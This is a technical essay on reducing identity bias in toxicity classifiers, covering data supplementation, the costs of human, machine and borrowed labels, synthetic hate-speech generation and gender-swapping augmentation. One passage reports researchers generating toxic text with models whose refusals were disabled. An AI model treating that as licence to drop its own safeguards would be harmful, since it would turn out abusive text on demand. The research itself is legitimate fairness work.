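Reichert and colleagues conclude that the bias shrank, based on a fall in the ratio of the two false positive rates from about 3 to about 2. But the difference between the rates, which FPED measures, grew from 2 percentage points to 5. The difference seems the better guide here. The published rates are rounded to whole percentages, so the original ratio could have been anywhere from under 2 to 7, while the difference grew regardless of rounding. Someone writing a harmless comment about their religion also became almost four times as likely to have it flagged.

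Most of that rise probably comes from the higher share of toxic comments and has little to do with identity. Raising that share from 8% to 50% multiplies the odds of "toxic" by about 11.5. Reichert and colleagues kept the cut-off at 0.5, so a comment with an 8% chance of being toxic under the original mix could now reach that cut-off. Dixon and colleagues avoided this problem by adding few texts and choosing a new cut-off for each classifier. Anyone who changes the overall label share should at least choose a new cut-off.

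The false negative rates fell, as expected, but the published values can't be rates in the usual sense. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless comments and missed 8% of toxic ones would have an AUC of at least 0.89, but the reported AUC is 0.76.

Reichert and colleagues also changed one category at a time, in batches of 10,000 comments, and retrained the network at each step. The AUC rose in all four series. The effects on the gap between comments with and without an identity varied:

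| Change to the training data | Gap in false positives | Gap in false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer harmless comments with an identity | slightly wider | slightly narrower |
| Fewer harmless comments without one | slightly narrower | slightly wider |
| More toxic comments with an identity | closes at 10,000, then widens | much narrower |
| More toxic comments without one | narrower | unchanged |

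Both series that added toxic comments raised false positives overall and lowered false negatives. In the third row, the two false positive rates differed when the training data had no toxic identity comments, became equal at 10,000, and then diverged again up to the "fully balanced" 50,000. If the other three categories each had 50,000 comments throughout, only 17% of the identity comments were toxic at 10,000, compared with 50% of the others. The balanced dataset therefore had more toxic identity comments than it needed to equalize the false positive rates.

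Pooling all identities into one category also had a drawback. On 1,984 tweets by members of the US House of Representatives that mentioned an identity, all presumed harmless, the rebalanced classifier flagged 6.9% and Perspective flagged 10.3%. But the tweets that only the rebalanced classifier flagged included a Ramadan greeting and a message for Transgender Day of Visibility. Reichert and colleagues attributed this to the training data, where most identity mentions concerned gender or race and few concerned religion or sexuality. The formula should therefore be worked out for each term separately, because a pool can be balanced overall even when individual terms in it are not.

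### When to stop

The formula gives a sensible upper limit for harmless additions, since going past it would make the term a sign of harmlessness. Smaller additions also help, because the toxic share after m additions, rn/(n + m), falls steeply at first. For "gay", the first 868 texts, a fifth of the total, halve the share from 57.4% to 28.7%. The factor by which the word alone multiplies the odds of "toxic" drops from nearly 13 to under 4, and the remaining 3,450 texts bring that factor down to 1. A team with a limited budget will therefore usually do better to add some texts for every badly skewed term than to add the full number for one.

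*Slice Tuner* (2020) gives a general procedure for deciding how many training examples to add to each group. It estimates a learning curve for each group, which shows how fast the errors on that group fall as its data grow, and spends the budget where the curves predict the largest gains in accuracy and fairness. Adding data for one group can change the errors on another, so the method re-estimates the curves as new data arrive. In the paper's tests, this method beat simpler ways of spending the same budget, even when the curves were unreliable.

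Recent work on hate speech also supports covering many groups. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models write texts about 34 identity groups and kept 67,000 of 791,000 labelled samples as a group-balanced training set. Covering more groups improved the detectors by more than the extra data alone explained. When detectors did badly on a group, training on texts about all groups worked better than training on texts about that group alone.

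Adding examples can also reduce accuracy. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) reports that oversampling cut the accuracy of DistilBERT, a small language model, from 69.4% to 47.5% on a collection with much implicit hate speech, apparently because the synthetic samples added noise. Accuracy held up on collections with more explicit hate speech. The experiment did not aim to balance groups, but it is a reason to check the results before adding all the planned examples.

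In practice, this means adding the texts in batches, perhaps a fifth of the formula's number at a time, and retraining several times after each. Stopping early makes sense if the false positive rates for the affected terms no longer improve by more than the variation between training runs. It also makes sense if BNSP AUC falls on real comments about the group, since beyond some point the model clears more harmless comments only by missing more toxic ones. The acceptable balance between the two depends on what the site does with flagged comments, so someone should decide it before the first batch. The comments used for these checks have to be separate from the final test set, or the final score will overstate the model's performance.

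## Where to get the extra examples and what they cost

A team that knows how many examples it needs can get them from four places. It can label new comments from its own site, use text that it can safely assume has the right label, borrow from datasets that others have labelled, or ask a language model to write them. The four compare as follows for 1,000 harmless texts containing "gay":

| Source | Price | Label errors | Likeness to the site's comments |
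|---|---|---|---|
| New comments, human labels | $200 to $1,300 | an expert disagreed with 12% of crowd labels in one test | same site |
| Text assumed to be harmless | the cost of checking a sample | 0.5% for Wikipedia articles | different style and topics |
| Other labelled datasets | free, apart from checks | depends on how well the definitions match | different site, period and users |
| Language models | a few dollars | people disagreed with 13% of machine labels in one test | fluent, but with habits of its own |

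### New comments from the same site

New comments from the same site are the natural first choice because they resemble the comments the classifier will process. But harmless comments containing the needed word are rare, and that rarity caused the bias. Dixon and colleagues therefore expected that collecting more of them could be "prohibitively expensive or impossible".

In the Wikipedia collection, about 370 of the 159,686 comments are harmless and contain "gay". That is 0.23%, so finding 1,000 such comments by labelling at random would take about 430,000 labels.

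*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) reports a cost of $416 for labels on 5,000 German TikTok comments, or $0.083 each, with a single annotator for most comments. Using three annotators per text costs more. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy et al., 2021) reports a cost of about $5,000 for 9,667 tweets, or $0.52 each. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives £0.41, about $0.55, for a sentiment task. At these rates, 430,000 labels would cost between $36,000 and $240,000.

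But labelling at random is a poor way to look for a word. A team can search its archive for "gay" first and have people label only the comments that contain it. About 43% of those are harmless, so 2,350 labels are enough:

| Term | Comments to search | Labels needed after the search | Price at $0.083 per label | Price of labelling at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gay" | 430,000 | 2,350 | $195 | $36,000 |
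| "lesbian" | 3.3 million | 1,300 | $110 | $270,000 |
| "transgender" | 6.2 million | 1,240 | $100 | $510,000 |

(The last two rows are rough, because Dixon and colleagues published rounded frequencies.)

So the labels are cheap even for rare terms, and the constraint is the size of the archive. A large platform may well have six million old comments, but a small forum won't, so "impossible" is a fair description there. The team also has to leave out most of the toxic comments the search finds, because otherwise 57% of the new comments containing "gay" will be toxic, as before.

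Toxic comments about a small group are harder to find. "Lesbian" occurs in about 0.1% of toxic comments, so finding 1,000 toxic comments that contain it would require an archive of roughly 10 million comments, even at this collection's inflated share of toxic comments. A search for the group's name also misses attacks that use a slur or a stereotype instead.

Rahman and colleagues looked for hateful tweets without a word list. They trained five kinds of classifier on five older datasets, kept every tweet that at least one classifier scored above a threshold, and had people label a random selection. Of the labelled tweets, 14.1% were hateful, compared with an earlier estimate of under 3% for Twitter as a whole. The other 86% are also useful for supplementation, because they are harmless tweets that a classifier scored highly, and a biased classifier's training data lacks this kind of counterexample.

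Active learning, in which a classifier picks the texts that people label next and retrains on their answers, did better still in a retrospective test on the same data. It found about 80% of the hateful tweets at half the cost. Hakimi and colleagues, however, found no reliable advantage over random selection. They had already used a language model to filter out comments unrelated to immigration, and more than a fifth of the remaining comments were hostile to immigrants. Active learning probably helps only while the wanted texts are rare.

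Human labels on such material are far from perfect. Agreement among Hakimi and colleagues' annotators was between 0.43 and 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. An expert who relabelled 120 of the comments agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. Agreement had been only 0.175 (on a slightly different measure) in an earlier pilot with one overall question, so the researchers split the question in two. Annotators first said whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed them negatively. This design is worth copying when supplementing data, since the first answer also records which group the comment is about.

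### Machine labels on real comments

GPT-5.2 was a cheaper labeller in the same experiment. It answered the two questions for all 25,974 comments in the filtered pool for $28, about $0.001 per comment. Classifiers trained on nearly all of these labels did better than classifiers trained on 3,800 human ones. At that price, labelling 430,000 randomly chosen comments would cost under $500. Some models cost more. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* estimates $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, if it uses 10,000 tokens (word fragments) on each.

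How the question is asked strongly affects the labels. GPT-5.2 labelled 21.8% of the comments as hostile when asked the two questions, but 30.2% when asked a single overall question. Qwen3.5, an openly available model, labelled 30.6% as hostile even with two questions. Only the two-question version of GPT-5.2 produced classifiers whose balance of false positives and false negatives matched that of classifiers trained on human labels. The other versions over-flagged comments about border control and competition for jobs.

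For supplementation, over-flagging is the more damaging mistake. A labeller that over-flags throws away the harmless comments that look most like abuse, and the classifier would learn most from those. The team would still get its 1,000 harmless texts, but they would be easy to classify. People should therefore check samples of both the comments the model rejected as toxic and those it accepted.

### Text that is safe to assume harmless

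Dixon and colleagues avoided both the search and the labelling by taking their additions from Wikipedia articles. They assumed the text was harmless because published articles rarely contain insults. To check, they had 1,000 samples labelled, and 99.5% were harmless. At that rate, about 23 of the 4,620 texts they added had the wrong label. Allowing for sampling error, the number could be anywhere from 8 to 54, but even 54 would be an error rate of about 1.2%, far below that of most crowd labels.

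Zhang and colleagues object to supplementation because of its "high cost for extra data collection and annotation", but this experiment gives that objection little support. Someone has to select the additions by identity term, label and length, but a program can match the terms and lengths, and checking 1,000 texts would cost between $83 and $550 at the rates above. However, the experiment was cheap only because it needed harmless text, which is easy to recognise by its source.

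There is no equivalent source of toxic text. Even among the comments that Wikipedia users wrote around the time they were blocked for personal attacks, only 16.9% were attacks. Labeling every comment that contains "gay" as toxic would be wrong 43% of the time. Most other classification tasks have no such source for any label. For example, a company that sorts customer messages by urgency can't find a source where every message that mentions a wheelchair user is routine. Product reviews are a partial exception, because their star ratings can serve as sentiment labels.

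The source of the extra examples can also cause problems, even when every label is correct. All 4,620 additions were harmless and came from an encyclopaedia, so a classifier could learn that encyclopaedic prose is harmless and still treat "gay" as a warning sign everywhere else. This would not show up in the overall label count. After the additions, the toxic share for "gay" is close to 9.6% overall, but it is still 57.4% among texts that read like comments. Correcting a shortage of short comments with long ones has the same problem.

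Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that articles are a "slightly different domain", but they did not measure how much this difference weakened their results. False positives fell on their template sentences, which don't read like an encyclopaedia, so the classifier must have applied some of what it learned to other styles. Style could still account for part of the remaining bias. To test this, one could write the same harmless statements about gay people in the style of an article and in the style of a comment, then compare the scores. If only the article versions score low, the classifier has learned from the additions to treat that style as harmless.

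### Datasets that others have labelled

Examples borrowed from another dataset are free and already labeled by people. This approach has worked well at least once, when Zhang and colleagues used Wikipedia comments to repair a classifier trained on forum comments. But it raises three practical problems before any statistical ones.

Public datasets tend to have few examples of the same groups. HateXplain contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, labelled by targeted group. According to *PersonaHate*, the three most common groups account for 44.4% of HateXplain's labelled instances and the ten rarest for 2.7%.

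Datasets also differ in what they count as hateful. *PersonaHate* reports that Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of about 85 on one benchmark and 56 on another. F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and is high only if a detector catches most hateful texts and most of its flags are correct. Extra examples from a dataset with a looser or stricter definition will be labeled according to that definition.

A dataset may also have very few authors. Rahman and colleagues point out that one user wrote 96% of the racist tweets in a widely used set of racist and sexist tweets. A classifier trained on this set may learn to recognise that user's writing.

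A borrowed dataset can create a new spurious correlation between the source of a text and its label. The best evidence comes from medicine. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to detect disease in chest x-rays from four hospital datasets. They compared training on one hospital's data with training on two hospitals' data, and tested on both hospitals each time. They divided patients into four groups, by hospital and by whether they had the disease, and measured accuracy on the group with the worst results. Adding the second hospital lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 settings (43%), even though the test included that hospital.

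This happens because hospitals differ in how common a disease is. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.8% of the images in one dataset and 1.3% in another. Knowing the hospital therefore helps to predict the disease in the combined data, and the networks could easily recognise the hospital. A network trained to tell two of the datasets from the other two did so with 99.6% accuracy from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for patients whom a guess based on the hospital alone would classify correctly and fell for everyone else, as we would expect if the networks were guessing from the hospital.

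Compton and colleagues then removed disease-free images from the dataset with less disease until both datasets had the same share of diseased images. Balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 cases, but it beat training on one hospital in only 33. In the 61 cases where adding the second hospital had already helped, balancing made performance worse in 26, probably because it discarded data.

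The same mechanism should apply to text, because text also carries traces of the website it came from, such as typical length, slang, formatting and topics. For most diseases, the harm was greatest when the disease was much less common in the added dataset than in the original. Adding only harmless texts is the extreme case, because none of the added examples are positive.

The 43% figure for hospital images should not carry over to comments. A scanner leaves a mark on every image, but a six-word comment may contain no trace of its source. The hospitals' datasets were also of broadly similar size, whereas Dixon and colleagues enlarged theirs by only 3.6% and lost almost no performance on the ordinary test set. And a comment classifier usually runs on one site, so even if it has learned that article prose is harmless, it will rarely see any article prose to misclassify. The more likely problem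 is that the added examples help less than their number would suggest.

To test whether a model could use the source of the added texts as a shortcut for predicting toxicity, a team can train a small classifier to tell the added harmless texts from an equal number of original harmless texts, matched for identity terms and length. If the classifier does little better than chance, the source can't serve as a shortcut. If it succeeds nearly every time, the team should take both toxic and harmless texts from the new source, in the same proportion as in the original data.

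### Text written by language models

Language models can produce any amount of text about any group for very little money. In *PersonaHate*, the largest recent experiment of this kind, generating 791,283 texts cost about $120 in fees, plus about 40 hours of computing time for the models the researchers ran themselves. Labelling the texts cost extra.

Language models readily write harmless examples, but many refuse to write abusive ones. In one study, researchers sent eight models 155,380 requests each. Every request described a fictional character and asked for a short monologue giving the character's positive or negative views about one of 34 groups. Claude 3 Haiku complied with 12.3% of the requests and Llama 3.1 8B with 99.2%. After a keyword filter removed the obvious refusals, another 8.6% of the outputs turned out to be disclaimers or abstract discussions of hate speech.

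The texts the models did produce were often mild. Half the requests asked for negative views, but only 13.9% of the texts counted as hate speech, and 3.6% of those from GPT-4o-mini. Texts requested as hateful therefore still need to be labeled. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

*PersonaHate* labelled a text hateful if at least four of six language models and moderation tools flagged it. On 400 of the texts, these labels matched the majority vote of three human annotators 87% of the time. The same method did less well on real posts from HateXplain. It caught 91.8% of the hateful posts, but about a quarter of the posts it labelled hateful were harmless according to the human labels. If those mistakes fall mainly on certain groups, the new training data will contain the bias it was supposed to remove.

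Repetition is another weakness of synthetic data. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, used models with their refusals disabled to turn neutral sentences into toxic ones. The human-written data contained 390 different insults and the synthetic sets between 293 and 386, but the bigger difference was in how often the most common ones appeared. One model used a single swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times. Systems trained on the synthetic data were worse at rewriting toxic text politely, which is a different task from classification. The number of different insults can't fully explain this, because the set with 386 gave one of the weaker results.

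Describing a different speaker in each request makes the generated texts more varied. In *PersonaHate*, this raised the average distance in meaning between GPT-4o-mini's texts from 0.42 to 0.58, where 0 would mean that they all had the same meaning. Human judges thought 59% of the experiment's texts were written by humans.

What matters in the end is whether such text improves a classifier on real posts, and here the results are modest. Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026), in *ToxiGAN*, kept half of the training data from each of four hate speech datasets and filled the other half with additions from various sources. With BERT, a small language model that they trained as the classifier, the average F1 for hateful posts was:

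| Additions | F1 for hateful posts |
|---|---|
| none | 44.0 |
| text from GPT-4.1 | 42.7 |
| text from GPT-4o | 43.9 |
| repeated copies of real toxic posts | 44.6 |
| text from Mistral, shown five real posts each time | 45.5 |
| the original real posts | 46.4 |

Adding text from the two OpenAI models was no better than adding nothing, and much worse on HateXplain, where GPT-4.1 lowered the score from 34.6 to 26.0. Li and colleagues suspect that safety training made these models write milder abuse. That fits the low rate of hate speech in *PersonaHate*, but they did not measure how toxic the two models' texts were. Their own system, which trains small generators on real toxic posts, scored highest, at 46.7.

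*PersonaHate* reports more encouraging results. Further training on its 67,000 balanced texts raised the average F1 of all four existing detectors it tried. One of its four benchmarks, however, consists of text from language models and covers the same 34 groups. Separating that benchmark from the three with human-written posts changes the picture:

| Detector | Machine-written benchmark | Average of three human-written benchmarks |
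|---|---|---|
| Detoxify (BERT version) | 75.4 → 86.8 | 69.6 → 71.6 |
| Detoxify (RoBERTa version) | 78.1 → 87.1 | 69.1 → 69.8 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 79.4 → 87.8 | 73.8 → 73.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7 → 87.1 | 77.1 → 76.3 |

For a detector already trained on human-written data, the synthetic texts bring an average gain of 8.3 points on machine-written text and less than half a point on human posts. They are more useful to a team that has no labelled data. A 184-million-parameter model trained only on *PersonaHate* averaged 73.7 on the three human-written benchmarks, about the same as LFTW-RoBERTa.

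An older experiment with smaller models suggests mixing methods. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (Casula and Tonelli, 2024) added about 30,000 synthetic posts to 1,000 real ones. Generated text raised F1 for hateful posts from 65.2 to at most 70.0. Random word edits to the real posts, such as swapping words or inserting synonyms, raised it to 71.4 with much less computation, and the best combination of the two reached 72.2. Only 36% to 66% of the usable posts generated for a particular kind of group were about that kind of group, depending on the model and the method. A team that counts the posts it requested for each group, rather than the posts that are actually about that group, could therefore end up with a very different balance from the one it planned.

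It also helps to have the same model write both the toxic and the harmless examples, because a classifier can then learn little about the label from the model's style. *ToxSyn-PT* (2025), a Portuguese dataset, does this. It started from 160 human-written sentences, 40 toxic and 40 harmless about Black people and the same number about women. It also includes neutral text about other subjects so that classifiers rely less on mentions of particular groups.

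One common quality check can delete the very examples a team set out to add. Casula and Tonelli trained a classifier on their 1,000 real posts and kept a generated text only if the classifier's prediction matched the label they had requested. This removes many mislabelled texts, but a classifier that treats "gay" as a sign of toxicity will mark harmless sentences containing "gay" as toxic, and the filter will delete them. The checker has to be a person, or a model that has passed the template tests for the relevant groups.

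## Making gender-swapped copies of training sentences

Gender swapping needs no new comments and no new labels, because a program makes the copies and each one keeps its original's label.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, introduced the method for programs that work out which person a pronoun refers to. In their training data, over 80% of the people who appeared with a gendered pronoun were male. On one set of test sentences, their neural program scored 26.6 F1 points higher when the pronoun matched the gender stereotype for an occupation than when it didn't. After they replaced the names in the data with neutral codes and added swapped copies, the difference fell to 5.9 points.

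Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, arrived at the same idea independently and named it counterfactual data augmentation. If D is a set of texts x with labels y, and c is the function that swaps the words, the augmented set is

D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D}

The same y appears on both sides, so the method never asks anyone whether the copy deserves its label.

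### From word list to copy

The procedure has five steps:

1. Build a list of word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress".
2. Find every word in the training texts that is on the list.
3. Replace all of them in a single pass.
4. Give the copy the original's label.
5. Add the copy to the training set.

Lu and colleagues picked their 124 word pairs by hand, while Zhao and colleagues used crowd workers. Five workers marked each phrase from part of the data as male, female or neither, and rewrote the gendered ones for the other gender. A program then extracted the word changes and, where workers disagreed, mostly kept the most common one.

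The crowd method takes longer but starts from the words that occur in the data, which matters for abusive text. The list by Lu and colleagues includes "abbot" and "abbess" but no gendered swear words, which are far more common in toxic comments. Some of its pairs are also doubtful, such as "governor" with "matron" and "manager" with "manageress". Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, point out that the second pair may do harm, because it treats "manager" as a male word when it has become neutral.

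Step 3 uses a single pass because a program that first changed every "he" to "she" and then every "she" to "he" would turn both words into "he". In a single pass, "men and women" becomes "women and men".

It is safest to set the test data aside before making any copies. Otherwise a sentence can end up in the training set and its copy in the test set, and the classifier's score will look better than it should.

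### Pronouns and protected phrases

English pronouns don't pair off neatly:

| Original | Replacement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "he", "she" | "she", "he" | "he left" → "she left" |
| "him" | "her" | "I saw him" → "I saw her" |
| "his" | "her" or "hers" | "his car" → "her car", but "it is his" → "it is hers" |
| "her" | "him" or "his" | "I saw her" → "I saw him", but "her car" → "his car" |
| "hers" | "his" | "it is hers" → "it is his" |

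Both 2018 papers used part-of-speech tags, which show whether "her" is an object or a possessive. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) used a grammatical parser to choose between "her" and "hers". Ready-made tools need checking for these distinctions. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) presents a Python package with a swap function, and the word list in its usage example pairs "his" with "hers", which would turn "his car" into "hers car" if applied literally.

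*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a set of rules for swapping gendered words. The method compares a language model's answers to prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. This requires swapped text for every answer during training, so the paper uses fixed rules instead of a slower language model. The program changes "her" to "him" if it follows a verb like "gave" or comes just before a word like "tomorrow", and to "his" otherwise. Applying the swap twice brings back the original text. This provides a quick test for any word list, since a pair that works in only one direction will fail.

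The program does not change quotations, computer code, web and email addresses, or fixed phrases in which a listed word does not describe a person. It also swaps "black" and "white", so it has to protect phrases such as "White House", "Black Friday" and "white wine". Protecting quotations seems a mistake for toxicity data. People who argue online quote each other's insults, and if the program leaves those unswapped, the words for women in them remain linked to the toxic label.

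These rules fail to change names, and they swap gendered words for everyone in the text, including people who have nothing to do with the comparison.

### Names

If a program swaps pronouns but not names, "John lost his keys" becomes "John lost her keys". The two 2018 papers dealt with this mismatch differently.

Zhao and colleagues used a program to replace each name with a code, keeping the same code for that name throughout a document, so that the copy would read "E1 lost her keys". Removing the names lowered the neural program's F1 on the ordinary data from 67.7 to 66.4, and adding the swapped copies then lowered it only to 66.2. A classifier trained on such text would also need the names removed from every live comment before scoring it.

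Lu and colleagues left a gendered word unchanged if it referred to a named person, so that "Queen Elizabeth" would not become "King Elizabeth". Hall Maudslay and colleagues object that this can strengthen the bias. Their example is a text about Tom, a "successful and powerful executive". Because "he" refers to Tom, it stays in the copy, and the training data then contain two texts that link "he" to executives instead of one. The results of Lu and colleagues are consistent with this objection. The difference in how a language model connected occupations with men and with women fell by 85% when they swapped every listed word, but by only 46% when they left words that referred to named people unchanged.

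Hall Maudslay and colleagues instead swap the names too. They took the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender from US Social Security records and paired them by how common each name is and how strongly it is associated with one gender. Matching by frequency alone could pair "John" with "Taylor", which both men and women use, so the swapped text might still be about a man. Matching by gender alone could pair "James" with the rare "Sybil", which would then appear almost entirely in texts that had been about men and become a new marker for those texts.

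Their program therefore plots each name by how often it is used for its main gender and how often it is used for the other gender. It then pairs the names so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. A separate program identifies which words are names, so that the "rose" in a garden isn't swapped.

They tested this on word embeddings. In the original embeddings, the words most associated with gender formed two clear clusters, one male and one female. Swapping names as well as other gendered words made the clusters 49% less pure on average, and no other method they tried had much effect on them. They also measured the performance of a film-review classifier built on the embeddings, but this test was less conclusive. Leaving names unswapped is probably a tolerable shortcut for short comments, where names are rarer and seldom predict the label.

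### Why the copies balance the labels

A training set of four sentences is enough to see the effect:

| Original | Label | Copy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Women can't drive." | sexist | "Men can't drive." | sexist |
| "She belongs in the kitchen." | sexist | "He belongs in the kitchen." | sexist |
| "She won the race." | not sexist | "He won the race." | not sexist |
| "He fixed my bike." | not sexist | "She fixed my bike." | not sexist |

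Of the three original sentences about women, two are sexist, and the only sentence about a man is not. A classifier could label three of the four correctly using gender alone. Adding the copies gives four sentences about women and four about men, with two sexist sentences in each group. P(sexist | woman) = P(sexist | man) = P(sexist) = 0.5, so gender no longer helps predict the label.

This works for any starting numbers. Suppose a sexist and c harmless texts are about women, and b sexist and d harmless texts are about men. Each group receives the other's texts as copies, so both end up with a + b sexist texts and c + d harmless ones. The share for each is

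(a + b) / (a + b + c + d)

which is the share for all the gendered texts at the start. Supplementation with harmless texts lowers the overall share of toxic ones, but swapping leaves this share where it was. It also balances the labels within every length band automatically, because a copy is almost exactly as long as its original.

But swapping only balances the two genders with each other. In the forum data that Borkan and colleagues studied, comments about men and about women are both toxic more often than average. Swapping would give both groups the same toxicity rate of around 14%, well above the overall 8%, so a classifier could still learn to treat any mention of gender as a sign of toxicity. Removing that link requires adding non-toxic comments about men and women, which is supplementation.

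### Keeping, dropping or halving

*FairLangProc* offers a two-sided version of the swap, which keeps the original sentence, and a one-sided version, which discards it. Running the one-sided version on the whole training set reverses the link between gender and label without weakening it, so it is the wrong choice for removing that link. In the four-sentence example, it would leave three sentences about men, two of them sexist, and one harmless sentence about a woman.

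Hall Maudslay and colleagues proposed counterfactual data substitution, which gives each document a 50% chance of having all its gendered words swapped and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The data stay the same size, so training takes no longer than on the original text. They also wanted to avoid a statistical oddity of doubled text, in which nearly every word occurs an even number of times. In most of their comparisons, substitution removed slightly more bias than doubling, though many of the differences were not statistically significant.

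Deciding each swap by coin toss balances the labels only on average. If 200 texts each mention one gender and half of them are sexist, the sexist shares for men and women will typically still differ by about 7 percentage points after random swapping. With 20,000 texts, the difference is typically 0.7 points. A team with little data should therefore keep both versions of each text, or swap exactly half of the texts for each combination of gender and label, so that the balance doesn't depend on chance.

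### The two assumptions behind the swap

Swapping does more to the data than make gender and label independent. Zhang and colleagues spell out what it takes for granted. Let X¬ be everything in a sentence except the gender it mentions, and let Q stand for probabilities in the ideal data that the training set ought to resemble. The two assumptions are

Q(X¬ | Z) = Q(X¬)

Q(Y | X¬, Z) = Q(Y | X¬)

According to the first, the rest of the sentence is equally likely whether it is about a man or a woman. According to the second, once the rest of the sentence is fixed, its gender makes no difference to the correct label. Together they guarantee the independence that both remedies aim for:

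Q(Y | Z) = Σₓ Q(Y | X¬ = x, Z) Q(X¬ = x | Z) = Σₓ Q(Y | X¬ = x) Q(X¬ = x) = Q(Y)

The reverse does not hold, so swapping requires a stronger assumption than supplementation does. Suppose 10% of the comments about each gender are toxic, but the toxic ones about women mostly attack their looks and those about men mostly attack their incomes. Gender and label are already independent, so supplementation would add nothing. Swapping would still add attacks on men's looks and women's incomes. This could help, because a classifier might otherwise learn to treat any comment on a woman's appearance as more likely to be toxic. But it would also train the classifier on comments that people seldom write.

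Neither assumption is always true. "He gives birth" violates the first, and "He belongs in the kitchen" arguably violates the second, because the stereotype that makes "She belongs in the kitchen" sexist exists only for women.

### The test on sexist tweets

Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, ran the main experiment on gender swapping in text classification. They trained classifiers on about 18,000 tweets that other researchers had collected by searching for terms such as "feminazi". Experts had labelled a third of the tweets as sexist. The classifiers tended to treat words for women as evidence of sexism, so "You are a good woman" was classified as sexist.

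Park and colleagues compared a convolutional network (CNN), a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which processes a text word by word and carries a running summary forward, and an α-GRU, which works in both directions and gives some words more weight than others. They swapped gendered words using the word pairs from Zhao and colleagues. They tested the networks on 576 pairs of template sentences (1,152 sentences in total), where the two sentences in each pair differed only in gender, and averaged each result over ten training runs.

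| Network | FNED | FPED | AUC, templates | AUC, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.305 → 0.164 | 0.263 → 0.104 | 0.635 → 0.676 | 0.906 → 0.898 |
| GRU | 0.301 → 0.044 | 0.254 → 0.040 | 0.633 → 0.657 | 0.887 → 0.879 |
| α-GRU | 0.315 → 0.114 | 0.306 → 0.098 | 0.631 → 0.667 | 0.890 → 0.879 |

These equality differences are easier to interpret than those for 50 terms. With two groups of equal size, the overall error rate is halfway between the groups' rates, so FPED is the distance between them. Gender swapping reduced the gap between the GRU's false positive rates for men and women from about 25 percentage points to 4, while AUC on the ordinary test fell by less than 0.01.

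Swapping removed about 85% of both gaps for the GRU, but only 46% of the gap in false negatives and 60% of the gap in false positives for the CNN. Park and colleagues suggest that networks that single out individual words, such as the CNN and the α-GRU, are more prone to this bias, which might explain why those two kept more of it. Another possible reason is that the word list, which came from a different collection of texts, missed gendered words that are common in tweets.

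The paper's abstract reports a larger reduction in gender bias, "90-98%". Swapping alone did not achieve that with any of the networks. The 98% is the fall in the GRU's FNED, from 0.301 to 0.006, when Park and colleagues combined swapping with word embeddings stripped of gender associations. FPED fell by 89% in the same test. The altered embeddings alone did little to reduce the GRU's bias and raised the CNN's FPED from 0.263 to 0.337.

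After swapping, the errors were nearly equal for men and women, but the template AUC was still only 0.66 to 0.68, which matters more to anyone who wants to use such a classifier. It scored a sexist sentence above a harmless one only about two times in three. If its scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.657 means that at the cut-off where the two error rates are equal, it wrongly flags about 39% of the harmless sentences and misses about 39% of the sexist ones. Zhang and colleagues saw much smaller gaps and no gain in template AUC when they repeated the experiment with 2,723 swapped tweets.

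Some of these errors come from a mismatch between the training labels and the test. The tweets are labeled for sexism, while the offensive templates use general insults such as "stupid" and "filthy", which are no less offensive when aimed at men. When Park and colleagues trained the same networks on 60,000 tweets labeled for general abuse, the template AUC was above 0.99 with either set of pretrained embeddings, and the gender gaps were at most 0.04 without any swapping.

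They then trained the model first on that larger collection and then on the sexist tweets. When they combined this with swapping and the altered embeddings, the α-GRU reached a template AUC of 0.912, an FNED of 0.055 and an FPED of 0.030. Its AUC on the ordinary test fell from 0.890 to 0.855, a larger drop than with swapping alone. Swapping made the errors more equal, but most of the gain in accuracy on the templates came from better data.

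### Swapping with pretrained models

Most text classifiers now start from a model such as BERT, which has already learned from a large amount of unlabelled text. Swapping the labelled sentences does nothing to that earlier text, where gender stereotypes are common. Even in 2018, the GRU's gaps were about twice as large with pretrained word embeddings as with random ones. (The version with random embeddings had a template AUC of 0.536, so its errors were more equal partly because it was close to guessing.)

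Pérez-Peralta and colleagues tested their package by training BERT on nine standard language tasks, with and without swapped copies. The average score hardly moved, from 77.4 to 77.5. To measure bias, they checked how much more closely the trained model associated men than women with mathematics as opposed to the arts. On average this association fell from 0.244 to 0.127. (The published table prints the second figure with a minus sign, but the nine values in its row average +0.127.)

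The whole improvement came from two of the nine tasks. The average association on the other seven rose slightly, from 0.146 to 0.158, and it doubled on one of them, judging the sentiment of film reviews. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and recommend repeating it with different random starting points. They suggest that swapping can fail when too few of the training sentences mention gender.

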